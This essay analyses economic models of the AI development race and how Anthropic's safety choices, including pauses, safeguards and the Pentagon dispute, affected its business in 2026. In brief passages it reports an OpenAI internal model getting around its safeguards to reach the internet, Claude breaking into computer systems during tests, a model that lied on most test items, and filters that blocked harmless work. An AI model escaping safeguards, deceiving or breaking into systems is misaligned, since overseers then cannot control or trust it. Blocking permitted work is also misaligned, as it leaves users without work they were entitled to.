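When more than two companies race, each has a smaller chance of winning and controls less of the total risk. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn study this in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a working paper about artificial general intelligence (AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people). UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of them work, summarises the results.

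One model of the race assumes that coming first is enormously valuable, that unsafe AI could cause a catastrophe, and that companies must divide their resources between speed and safety. In this model, as more companies join the race, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed, so development goes faster and a catastrophe becomes more likely.

Companies may keep racing even when they expect the race to leave them worse off. Suppose a company's owners would lose $100bn in a catastrophe. If the company stays out of the race, the chance of catastrophe is 50%, so the owners' expected loss is $50bn. Joining raises the risk to 55% but gives the company a one-in-three chance of a $120bn prize if there is no catastrophe. This reduces the expected loss to $37bn, so the owners join, although they would have preferred that nobody raced.

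This may explain why some executives invest billions in AI while calling for rules to restrain it. A rule that binds every firm can reduce the risk without letting a rival win the race. Executives may also have other motives, such as hindering new competitors.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a credible promise can help even without a rule. If one company convincingly commits to spend more on safety and move more slowly, its rivals should slow down as well, and every company may end up better off. The promise has to be hard to break, because a company could gain by persuading its rivals to slow down and then speeding up itself.

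The case for restricting computing power may be weaker when few companies are in the race, because extra resources may let each spend more on both safety and speed. A government project that put safety first could also encourage private companies to be more careful.

### Three labs in a hypothetical race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the difference between a race and a common rule. It models the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab uses 5% of its computing power for safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between making its AI more capable and serving customers. A lab that reaches the end of this period sooner has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of every lab.

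A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if

V ≥ N·r + κ·(N − 1)·π

V is how much the extra month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard H, the sum of the monthly rates of danger over the whole period. The chance of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−H), so a 75% chance means an H of about 1.39. N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how strongly the prize depends on arriving early, and π is the prize's share of the labs' combined value. Under a common rule, the labs accept the delay if V is at least r, because they count the whole risk and no lab falls behind another.

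Gan uses three labs, a discount rate of 0.25% a month, a κ of 0.075 and a π of 0.5. Under a common rule, a month's delay is worthwhile if it lowers H by at least 0.0025. A racing lab requires a cut of about 0.083, 0.075 of which comes from the fear of losing the prize. When the chance of catastrophe is 75%, that cut lowers the chance by about 2 percentage points. Three racing labs finish the period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised the labs' own payoffs would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the chance to 6%.

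These figures illustrate the argument and aren't predictions about real labs. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, and then chose κ so that racing labs would spend half of their computing power on capability research, as in the scenario. The speed of the race is therefore an assumption. The 69 months come from the model, but they would require labs to cut capability research from 50% of their computing power to 0.06%, and it is hard to imagine any lab accepting that. If the rule could delay labs by at most a year, the chance of catastrophe would still be 47%.

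The result also depends on the value of a head start, κ. If κ were half as large, racing labs would take about 29 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 49% without any rule.

One lab achieves much less by slowing down alone. If it cuts its research to the level of the common rule, its rivals reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. Gan finds that the race would also end, in theory, if every lab published its discoveries about capabilities immediately. None could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, labs would keep some findings private, and foreign rivals could use the ones they published.

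### Can rivals slow down without a rule?

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI voiced support for Amodei's September 2026 call for slower AI progress. Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect established companies. Fudenberg and Koh ask whether two companies that care only about profit could slow down without government help.

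In this model, the companies see each other's progress and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and AI poses no danger until it gets ahead of that research. After that, either company's AI could cause a disaster that ends both companies' profits. The companies can race at full speed or pace themselves, which means advancing only as fast as safety research allows.

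Let λ be the yearly risk of disaster when AI is ahead of safety research, which for simplicity stays constant. At full speed, a company's own progress raises its profit at a yearly rate of α, while its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of β. Safety research advances at a fraction g of full speed. Lasting cooperation on pacing is impossible if

λ < (1 − g)(α − β)

and permanent racing is impossible if

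λ > (1 − g)·α

Between these limits, the companies could settle into either racing or pacing. Suppose α is 15%, β is 10% and safety research advances at half of full speed. The limits are 2.5% and 7.5% a year. At a risk of 2%, both companies race because the faster growth in profits outweighs the danger. At 5%, both would earn more by pacing, but each still races if it expects its rival to race regardless. Above 7.5%, a company gains by holding back for a while, even against a rival that never slows down.

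Greater danger therefore makes restraint easier, but only if the companies recognise it. The limits also include only the companies' own profits. A 2% yearly risk of a disaster that kills millions of people would be terrible for society, but these two companies would still race at that level of risk. And if AI is already far ahead of safety research, the leading company may prefer to keep racing because safety would take too long to catch up.

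Secrecy makes cooperation harder. Fudenberg and Koh consider companies that can develop a model internally for some time before a rival sees it. The longer a company can do this, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival responds. Suppose the companies in the example discount future profits at 10% a year and the yearly risk is 3%. By the paper's formula, cooperation breaks down if they can hide their progress for more than about 16 months. At a risk of 5%, cooperation could survive about eight years of secrecy, because a company that broke away would face much more danger.

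Armstrong and colleagues found that information about rivals' progress could make a race more dangerous, but in Fudenberg and Koh's model it helps companies cooperate. In the older model, a team that learns its rival is close behind can respond only by cutting safety before the race ends. Fudenberg and Koh's companies can respond to each other over many years, so each knows that if it speeds up, the other will soon stop holding back. The newer assumption better fits companies that release several models a year, unless one of them can build a decisive lead in secret.

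### Where competition encourages safety

Many companies that sell AI products don't build their own models. A travel agency might use another company's model to answer customers, then lose money and trust when the chatbot gives wrong legal advice about a cancellation. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies one model provider that serves several such businesses competing with each other. The paper covers lesser harms, such as offensive or unqualified answers, and excludes catastrophic risks.

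Both the provider and its business customers can pay for extra safety training. In the main version of the model, only the business customers bear the cost of accidents. A business that makes its chatbot safer lowers its accident costs, which also helps it take sales from competitors. Suppose a travel agency spends $1m on safety, saves $700,000 in accident costs and takes $500,000 of profit from its rivals. The agency is $200,000 better off, but the travel industry as a whole loses $300,000.

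Tsoy finds that competing businesses generally invest more in safety than would maximise their joint profit. Customers also benefit from that investment, so it may not be too much for the public. The model provider may invest too little, because it can't recover the full value of its safety work through the fees it negotiates. If better training costs the provider $10m and saves its customers $15m, but lets it raise fees by only $8m, it won't pay for the training.

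A legal minimum for safety increases investment in Tsoy's model, although a very strict one could slow AI adoption or drive the provider out of the market. The paper covers only one provider in detail, so it offers little evidence on whether competition between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would close the gap.

### Why the models disagree

The models reach different conclusions largely because they differ in who bears the harm. The travel agency pays for its own chatbot's mistakes, so it has a reason to be safer than its rivals. In the models of Gan and of Fudenberg and Koh, a catastrophe ruins careful and careless companies alike, so being safer gives a company no advantage over its rivals after a disaster. An AI company can face both situations at once, so competition may push it both to stop its model from inventing facts and to rush through tests for dangers that would harm everyone.

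The incentive also depends on whether buyers notice safety. Tsoy includes the damage that accidents do to a business's reputation. In Gan's model, labs gain nothing from customers before the final prize, so customers can't reward a careful lab or leave a careless one. The model therefore omits the pressure that business buyers put on developers over accuracy and data security. This omission probably matters little for catastrophic risk, because buyers can hardly observe that risk.

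The hardest of these questions to settle is how large the prize is. Customers can often switch models easily, so a company that releases a product a few months early may not keep them for long. But if AI speeds up the research that produces the next model, a small lead could grow. The prize would then be larger than it appears from the current market, and winning it would depend on having the best internal model, which may not belong to the company with the best public one.

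The size of the prize also affects whether a promise to go slower works. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to slow down in response. In Gan's model of three labs, when one lab slows down slightly, its rivals also slow down if the prize is more than three times the rest of a lab's value, but speed up if it is smaller. A lab whose competitor holds back is more likely to win, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe, but it may also gain more from speeding up. A large prize strengthens the first effect.

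Nobody has tested these predictions against the behaviour of real AI companies. The models are most useful for showing which facts would matter, such as how long a technical lead lasts and how soon rivals find out about it.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" here is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

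The two-page accord sets out four layers of checks, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

- Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and after release. This covers cyber, biological and chemical risks, and companies should make sure that models don't break into computer systems in unintended ways.
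- An internal team should check that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator should assess the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board should receive reports from all of these groups and make sure the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord's text says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" eventually, but it creates no legal duties or penalties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." On the day of the signing, Trump backed a rapid expansion of data centres, and he plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety (The Straits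 Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

The accord could make AI safer at a given speed of development. A board committee that hears directly from auditors may learn of problems that managers would rather keep quiet. But the accord doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI or reduce the reward for being first, so each of the two companies in the example would still gain by going fast.

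Better safety work could even encourage companies to speed up. Gan calculates what would happen if the accord led every lab to raise the share of its computing power used for safety research from 5% to 25%. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, but labs would also move the rest of their computing power into capability research, raising its share from 50% to 75%. With the same share for safety and a common rule on speed, the chance of catastrophe would be about 4%. These numbers depend on the same assumptions as the rest of the model, and in reality labs with customers to serve wouldn't give up all their sales.

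The auditors could do more to slow the race if they also told each company how far its rivals had advanced. Fudenberg and Koh's results suggest that this would make it easier for companies to trust each other and hold back. But the accord doesn't require companies to publish their audit results or share them with competitors.

The regular meetings might eventually produce a common limit on speed. But competitors that agree to hold back their products risk breaking competition law, so they would probably need government approval. A limit that covered only the six signatories would also let Mistral and the Chinese developers keep racing. Turning the four layers into law would make the checks compulsory, but companies could still race unless the law also required them to pass a safety test before training or releasing a more capable model.

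## How have AI companies that invest in safety fared so far?

The AI company with the strongest reputation for safety has so far done well, although the race models show how a careful company could fall behind. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes the Claude models and got the highest grade in the summer 2026 AI Safety Index. It first sold shares to the public in November 2026, in the largest initial public offering on record. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) puts the proceeds at $81bn.

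The prospectus for that sale, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), says that a focus on safety may attract business customers, but that delaying or limiting models could slow Anthropic's gains against rivals that hold back less.

### How the companies compare

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16,956m, about 12 times the $1,382m it made a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The Next Web put OpenAI's revenue for the same quarter at about $10bn. Google and xAI are harder to compare because their AI models are part of much larger businesses.

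| Company | Quarterly revenue | Business customers | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $17.0bn (Q3 2026) | 11,900 that spent at least $100,000 in a year (September 2026) | About $1.75tn (November 2026) |
| OpenAI | About $10bn (Q3 2026) | More than 1 million of any size (November 2025) | $730bn (early 2026) |
| Google | $17.7bn for all cloud services (Q4 2025) | 8 million paid staff accounts for Gemini Enterprise (early 2026) | About $4tn for all of Alphabet (January 2026) |
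| xAI | No comparable figure | No comparable figure | $250bn (February 2026) |

Google's cloud revenue includes storage and ordinary computing, and its parent, Alphabet, makes most of its money from advertising. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, when xAI already owned the social network X. The valuations also date from months apart, and an AI company's value can double within a year.

Part of Anthropic's revenue lead over OpenAI comes from accounting. Many businesses buy Claude through a cloud company such as Amazon. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) points out in *Anthropic, First Read* that Anthropic books these sales gross, recording everything the customer pays as revenue and the cloud company's cut as a cost. If a customer pays $100 and the cloud company keeps $20, Anthropic reports $100 in revenue, while a company that books only its own share would report $80.

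Axios reported in October that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50bn, or about $70bn if the company counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. The same adjustment would raise OpenAI's third-quarter revenue to roughly $14bn and cut Anthropic's lead from 70% to about 20%.

Anthropic was also closer to making a profit than OpenAI. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had an operating loss of $567m, but an adjusted operating margin of 15% before stock-based pay and charitable donations. OpenAI reportedly had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9bn. Each company chooses its own adjustments, but the gap is too large for those choices to explain all of it.

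### What a delay costs

Anthropic earned more than 80% of its third-quarter revenue from models it had released within the previous six months, according to the prospectus. Total revenue was about $184m a day, so these models brought in at least $147m of that. Delaying all of them by six weeks would seem to cost about $6bn in revenue.

The real cost is probably lower, because most customers would keep paying for the old model until its replacement arrived. If a new model would raise Anthropic's revenue of $184m a day by 20%, a six-week delay would cost it about $1.5bn. If 5% of its business also moved to a rival for a year, it would lose another $3.4bn. The cost of a delay depends heavily on how many customers leave and how long they stay away.

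A model released late also has less time before a better one replaces it. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, so each of the first two was its newest Fable model for only 10 to 12 weeks. Prices also fell. Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens (the word fragments a model reads), and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists its successor at $8.

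### Models held back

Anthropic had a working version of Claude by the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly because it feared starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and has led the consumer market since. Claude went on sale in March 2023. An earlier launch might have won Anthropic many of those consumers, or it might have attracted little attention.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was so good at finding flaws in software that the company offered it only to selected organisations. Two months later Anthropic released a newer model in two forms. Anyone could use Fable 5, but its safeguards passed some questions on risky topics to a weaker model. A small group of vetted organisations got Mythos 5, the same model with fewer restrictions. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the Fable safeguards sometimes caught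 harmless requests but were triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

Anthropic grew quickly while it made these choices:

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth since previous quarter | Main safety decisions |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| January–March | $4.7bn | – | Refused the Pentagon's terms; dropped a promise to pause |
| April–June | $11.6bn | 144% | Restricted Mythos; released Fable 5 with strict safeguards |
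| July–September | $17.0bn | 47% | Made safeguards less intrusive |

Anthropic kept growing despite holding back Mythos, but an unrestricted release might have brought in more revenue. Anthropic was also short of computing power, and in the third quarter it spent $5.0bn on short-term computing contracts, which cost much more than long-term ones. A company that struggles to serve its existing customers loses less by withholding a model that needs a lot of computing power. Mowshowitz accepts that several of Anthropic's safety decisions were costly, but thinks it had to make some of them for other reasons.

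Safeguards can also make a model worse at harmless work. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of work done by typing commands into a computer. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) notes that the two models have identical weights and that cybersecurity safeguards caused the gap, even though the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity.

Customers couldn't avoid such restrictions by moving to OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the strongest cybersecurity abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers and warned that safeguards might slow or stop legitimate work. A company loses fewer customers over a safety measure when its main rival takes a similar one.

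### The Pentagon dispute

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for every lawful purpose, because those purposes could include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Department of War then designated the company a supply-chain risk, which can also lead defence contractors to stop using Claude.

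Anthropic sued, and in August a federal district court largely agreed that the government had retaliated against the company and violated its right to free speech. But a divided appeals court panel upheld the designation in September, and by late October Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case, as Nolan reports.

The military contract was worth up to $200m, roughly what Anthropic earned in a day by the third quarter. The designation could cost it much more by driving away other customers. The prospectus warns that some may delay purchases, buy nothing or demand extra protection in their contracts. Some people seem to have admired the refusal, and Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store that weekend.

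Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the next quarter, so the dispute did no visible harm overall. Still, a government has much more power than an ordinary customer. If a bank stops using Claude, Anthropic loses only that bank's business, but the government can also make other companies afraid to buy from Anthropic.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) in August 2026. It also stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after an internal model got around its safeguards and gained access to the internet.

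On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that no incident prompted the decision. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones. Both companies have acknowledged that slowing down has competitive disadvantages.

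Investors didn't seem worried about those costs. Anthropic's shares rose by more than 15% that day, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界 (*AI竞速“踩刹车”！Anthropic、OpenAI掌门人齐发声*, 2026). If the company was worth around $1.5tn beforehand, that added more than $200bn to its value. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, also links the rise to the news of the delay.

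That is weak evidence that investors reward caution, because they were also expecting Anthropic to publish an important result in cryptography, which would have shown how capable its models were. The shares had been on the market for less than two weeks and had already moved from 17% above the offer price to below it. We can't tell how much either piece of news affected the price from an event study of one company on one day. But the rise makes it unlikely that investors expected the delay to do serious damage.

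It's also too early to see an effect on sales. A model goes on sale months after its pretraining begins, so any sales lost because of the November delay would be lost in 2027. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was roughly unchanged between late September and late November, although OpenAI said it was growing rapidly. A 12-day break in training is unlikely to have affected sales that soon.

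### When safety rules gave way

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, quotes two people from Anthropic on the reasons. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, said the company couldn't make such commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the policy, said it had created enormous pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities.

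Karnofsky explains how a strict rule can make testing less honest. If a dangerous result would force a company to stop for six months and lose $20bn while its rivals carried on, the staff who run the test would be under pressure not to find one. Karnofsky doesn't believe that Anthropic made unreasonable judgments under this pressure. But in the race models, a promise to go slower persuades rivals to slow down only if it's hard to break, and Anthropic could drop its promise by rewriting its own policy.

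Gallagher also found problems at the other leading companies:

- OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, after rating it as highly capable in cybersecurity. The company's own framework seemed to require safeguards against misalignment for such a model. OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said the rule applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods.
- Google released an updated version of its Deep Think system that month. It scored more than twice as high on a test of abstract reasoning as Gemini 3 Pro, an earlier Google model. When asked about new safety tests, Google at first pointed to those it had run on Gemini 3 Pro.
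- xAI promised not to release any model that lied more than half the time on a certain test. A week later it released one that scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit didn't apply to a coding model.

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires companies to publish and follow a safety framework. The maximum fine is $1m per violation, an amount Anthropic took in every eight minutes in the third quarter. Anthropic also wrote a separate, weaker framework to satisfy the law, so its Responsible Scaling Policy isn't legally binding.

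The Responsible Scaling Policy still has some force within Anthropic. Rijo reports that the company told investors in November that it might "imminently" meet the policy's definition of dramatically faster progress caused by AI, which would trigger further safety requirements. Its training delay later that month went beyond anything it had promised. A company can therefore become more cautious after dropping a promise, but rivals can't rely on it to do so.

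### When customers complained

Customers also pushed Anthropic to change its safety measures. From 9 June 2026, it stored everything businesses sent to and received from its Mythos-class models (which include Fable) for 30 days, even if their agreements had let them use Claude without Anthropic keeping any data. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* describes this as part of its safety work.

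AI companies can spot misuse more easily if they store customers' data for a while, because a single request can look harmless even when it is part of a larger attack. But banks and hospitals have strong reasons not to leave confidential files with a supplier. Mowshowitz lists data retention among the likely reasons Anthropic did poorly compared with OpenAI in the third quarter. If so, business buyers' concern for their own privacy worked against a measure that protected other people.

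On 1 September Anthropic announced a system that stores the data on cloud servers that the customer controls and still checks for misuse. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) says that more than 100 customers helped to develop it. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable without any data retention, so for a few months Anthropic gave up some of its ability to detect misuse. Bonifacic's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (2026) reports that the option for customers to keep the data on their own servers became available in November.

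Fable 5.1 came out the same day as the September announcement. Anthropic said its safeguards would interrupt medical and biology questions 85% less often, and some users would see about 60% fewer interruptions related to cybersecurity. Axios linked these changes to customers' complaints about refusals.

A filter can stop fewer requests without making a model more dangerous. Suppose a filter stops 1,000 biology requests, 990 harmless and 10 dangerous. A better filter could stop only 150, including all 10 dangerous ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes a change of this kind, with the same biological safeguards but fewer false alarms. However, Fable 5.1 also allowed all users to search source code for security flaws, which helps both people who repair software and people who attack it.

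When customers complain, they can make safeguards more accurate as well as weaker, though they complain only about false alarms, not about the dangerous requests a filter misses.

### The race to the top

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that one careful company can make the whole industry safer. It can publish safety methods for others to copy and analyses of AI's risks that help the public judge every company. Its responsible practices can also attract talented people, so rivals have to match those practices to compete for staff.

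Recruitment is the most concrete part of this argument. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do so. Similar pressure sometimes comes from customers and the media.

The spread of safety frameworks fits his account. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI published a framework that December, and Google DeepMind published one in May 2024. But governments were also asking for such policies, and companies can copy a framework without following it. Rivals can also influence Anthropic. Kaplan said the company dropped its promise to pause because its rivals hadn't made similar commitments.

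This strategy works better for the leading company, but Amodei concedes that a careful company that stays in the lead also speeds up the race. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic goes further in its prospectus, claiming that it will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up its own AI research. The 14-day waiting period slows that work only slightly.

In October 2026 Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode listed nine of Anthropic's actions that seemed to conflict with its call for slower progress. They included $500bn of deals for computing power, heavy spending on automating AI research, the weaker scaling policy, and a letter to Congress in which the company blamed Claude's break-ins during tests on a "misconfiguration" instead of misaligned goals. Anthropic later retreated from that letter.

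Amodei replied that the spending was ordinary business, that the company needed flexibility in its policies, and that it could have handled some of the other matters better. He argued that Anthropic's costly safety decisions far outweighed Calvin's list. Those decisions included support for SB 53, the biological safeguards, the delay to Mythos and the refusal to sell to Chinese-owned companies. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, is less impressed by Anthropic's record on regulation, because it opposed a stronger California bill in 2024 before it endorsed SB 53. Amodei says the company argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed.

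Both lists can be accurate. Anthropic has given up substantial money for safety while also investing enormous sums in developing AI faster. Whether it has made the industry safer overall depends on what its rivals would have done without it, which nobody can observe.

### Other explanations for Anthropic's growth

Customers may simply have bought Claude because it was good at programming. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* attributes the success of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to its ability to handle many steps of software development. The slowdown in the third quarter supports this explanation. Mowshowitz writes that people disliked several of Anthropic's recent models while OpenAI's Astra was impressive. If customers were mainly paying for safety, a dip in the models' relative quality should have mattered less.

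Other things also changed that quarter. Price cuts and discounts took about $600m off Anthropic's revenue compared with the previous quarter. Without them, growth would have been about 52% instead of 47%. Some businesses may also have used less AI during the summer.

Anthropic also concentrated on business customers, who often pay far more than consumers. By September 2026, about 250 customers had each spent more than $10m over the previous year. Its net revenue retention was around 900%, meaning existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. Most of its growth therefore seems to have come from existing customers using Claude much more. A reputation for safety may have helped win these customers, but it can hardly explain a ninefold increase in their spending by itself.

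Some of that spending was accidental, such as the half a billion dollars that one client spent on Claude in a month, according to a consultant in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Anthropic also benefited from timing, since Claude Code came out in 2025, just as models were becoming good enough to complete long programming tasks. A rival that released the same product two years earlier would have sold much less.

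Access to capital explains less of how Anthropic has fared than one might expect. By the time it filed its prospectus, Anthropic had raised $141bn and still had $131bn, so it had spent only about $10bn more than its business brought in. But investors' money probably helped it secure computing power, because suppliers are more willing to sign long contracts with a company that can pay.

Safety may also have improved the models. If talented researchers join Anthropic because they care about safety, and then build a better programming tool, customers who care only about programming indirectly reward its safety culture. In the formula for a profitable safety investment, this would be part of m, the gain that doesn't depend on an accident. A study that compared equally capable models would miss this benefit, because it would hold constant the capability that the researchers had improved.

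Amodei's evidence for this is mostly what new employees told him, and people who have just accepted a job may give their new boss a flattering reason. Offers and resignations would be a better test. If Anthropic hired researchers for less than its rivals offered them, or lost fewer of them afterwards, its reputation would have a measurable value. If many left after it weakened its scaling policy, that would also be evidence that the reputation mattered to them.

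### Too few companies and too little time

With four companies, luck is hard to rule out. If safety had no effect on revenue, the safest of the four would still have the highest revenue a quarter of the time. Adding Meta, Mistral and the Chinese developers would help a little, but these companies also differ in home market, wealth and whether they give their models away.

The absence of a catastrophe matters even more. As in other industries where disasters are rare, a few years without one are likely even if the companies are careless. If each of the four companies had a 2% yearly risk of causing a catastrophe, there would be a 78% chance that none of them caused one in three years.

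Anthropic is also a well-known example because it succeeded. A company that cared more about safety and released nothing would have no revenue to compare, and one that ran out of money might already be forgotten. Studies of old firms have the same survivorship problem.

Even comparing sales before and after Anthropic changed Fable's safeguards wouldn't show how much revenue strict safeguards cost the company, because other things changed at the same time. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) announced a more capable model with looser data rules, fewer interruptions and an estimated 25% lower cost for typical work. If sales rose afterwards, any of these changes could be the reason. A developer could learn more by randomly assigning customers stricter or looser filters for harmless topics, keeping the model and price the same, and comparing how much they spent.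 No developer is known to have published such a test.

### Does founder control protect safety spending?

Anthropic's public shareholders have very little power to make it spend less on safety. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can elect most of the board. The seven co-founders jointly control one share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. These arrangements prevent a hostile bidder from taking over the company and cutting its costs, as GAF tried to do at Union Carbide after Bhopal.

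Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests against its mission of developing AI responsibly and the interests of the people it affects. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this could make some investors value the shares less, but any such discount was evidently too small to prevent a record offering.

These arrangements protect the founders' priorities, whether or not those include safety. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, and Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which owns xAI. Both companies scored much lower than Anthropic in the AI Safety Index. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's founders and employees can together overrule the trust, which he considers a good governance body but not an AI safety body. If the founders stopped caring about safety, shareholders would have little power to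 change that.

Founder control doesn't remove commercial pressure either. Anthropic changed its data rules and safeguards in September 2026, before it had any public shareholders, because customers objected. Its employees also own shares, so a falling share price could make it harder to retain staff.

Anthropic's contracts may limit it even more. Rijo puts its commitments at about $895bn over the next two decades, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. That averages $45bn a year, about two-thirds of Anthropic's yearly revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic had $146.6bn in cash, investments and available credit at the end of September, so it can easily afford a six-week delay. A pause that stopped its revenue from growing for several years would be much harder to afford, even if the founders wanted one.
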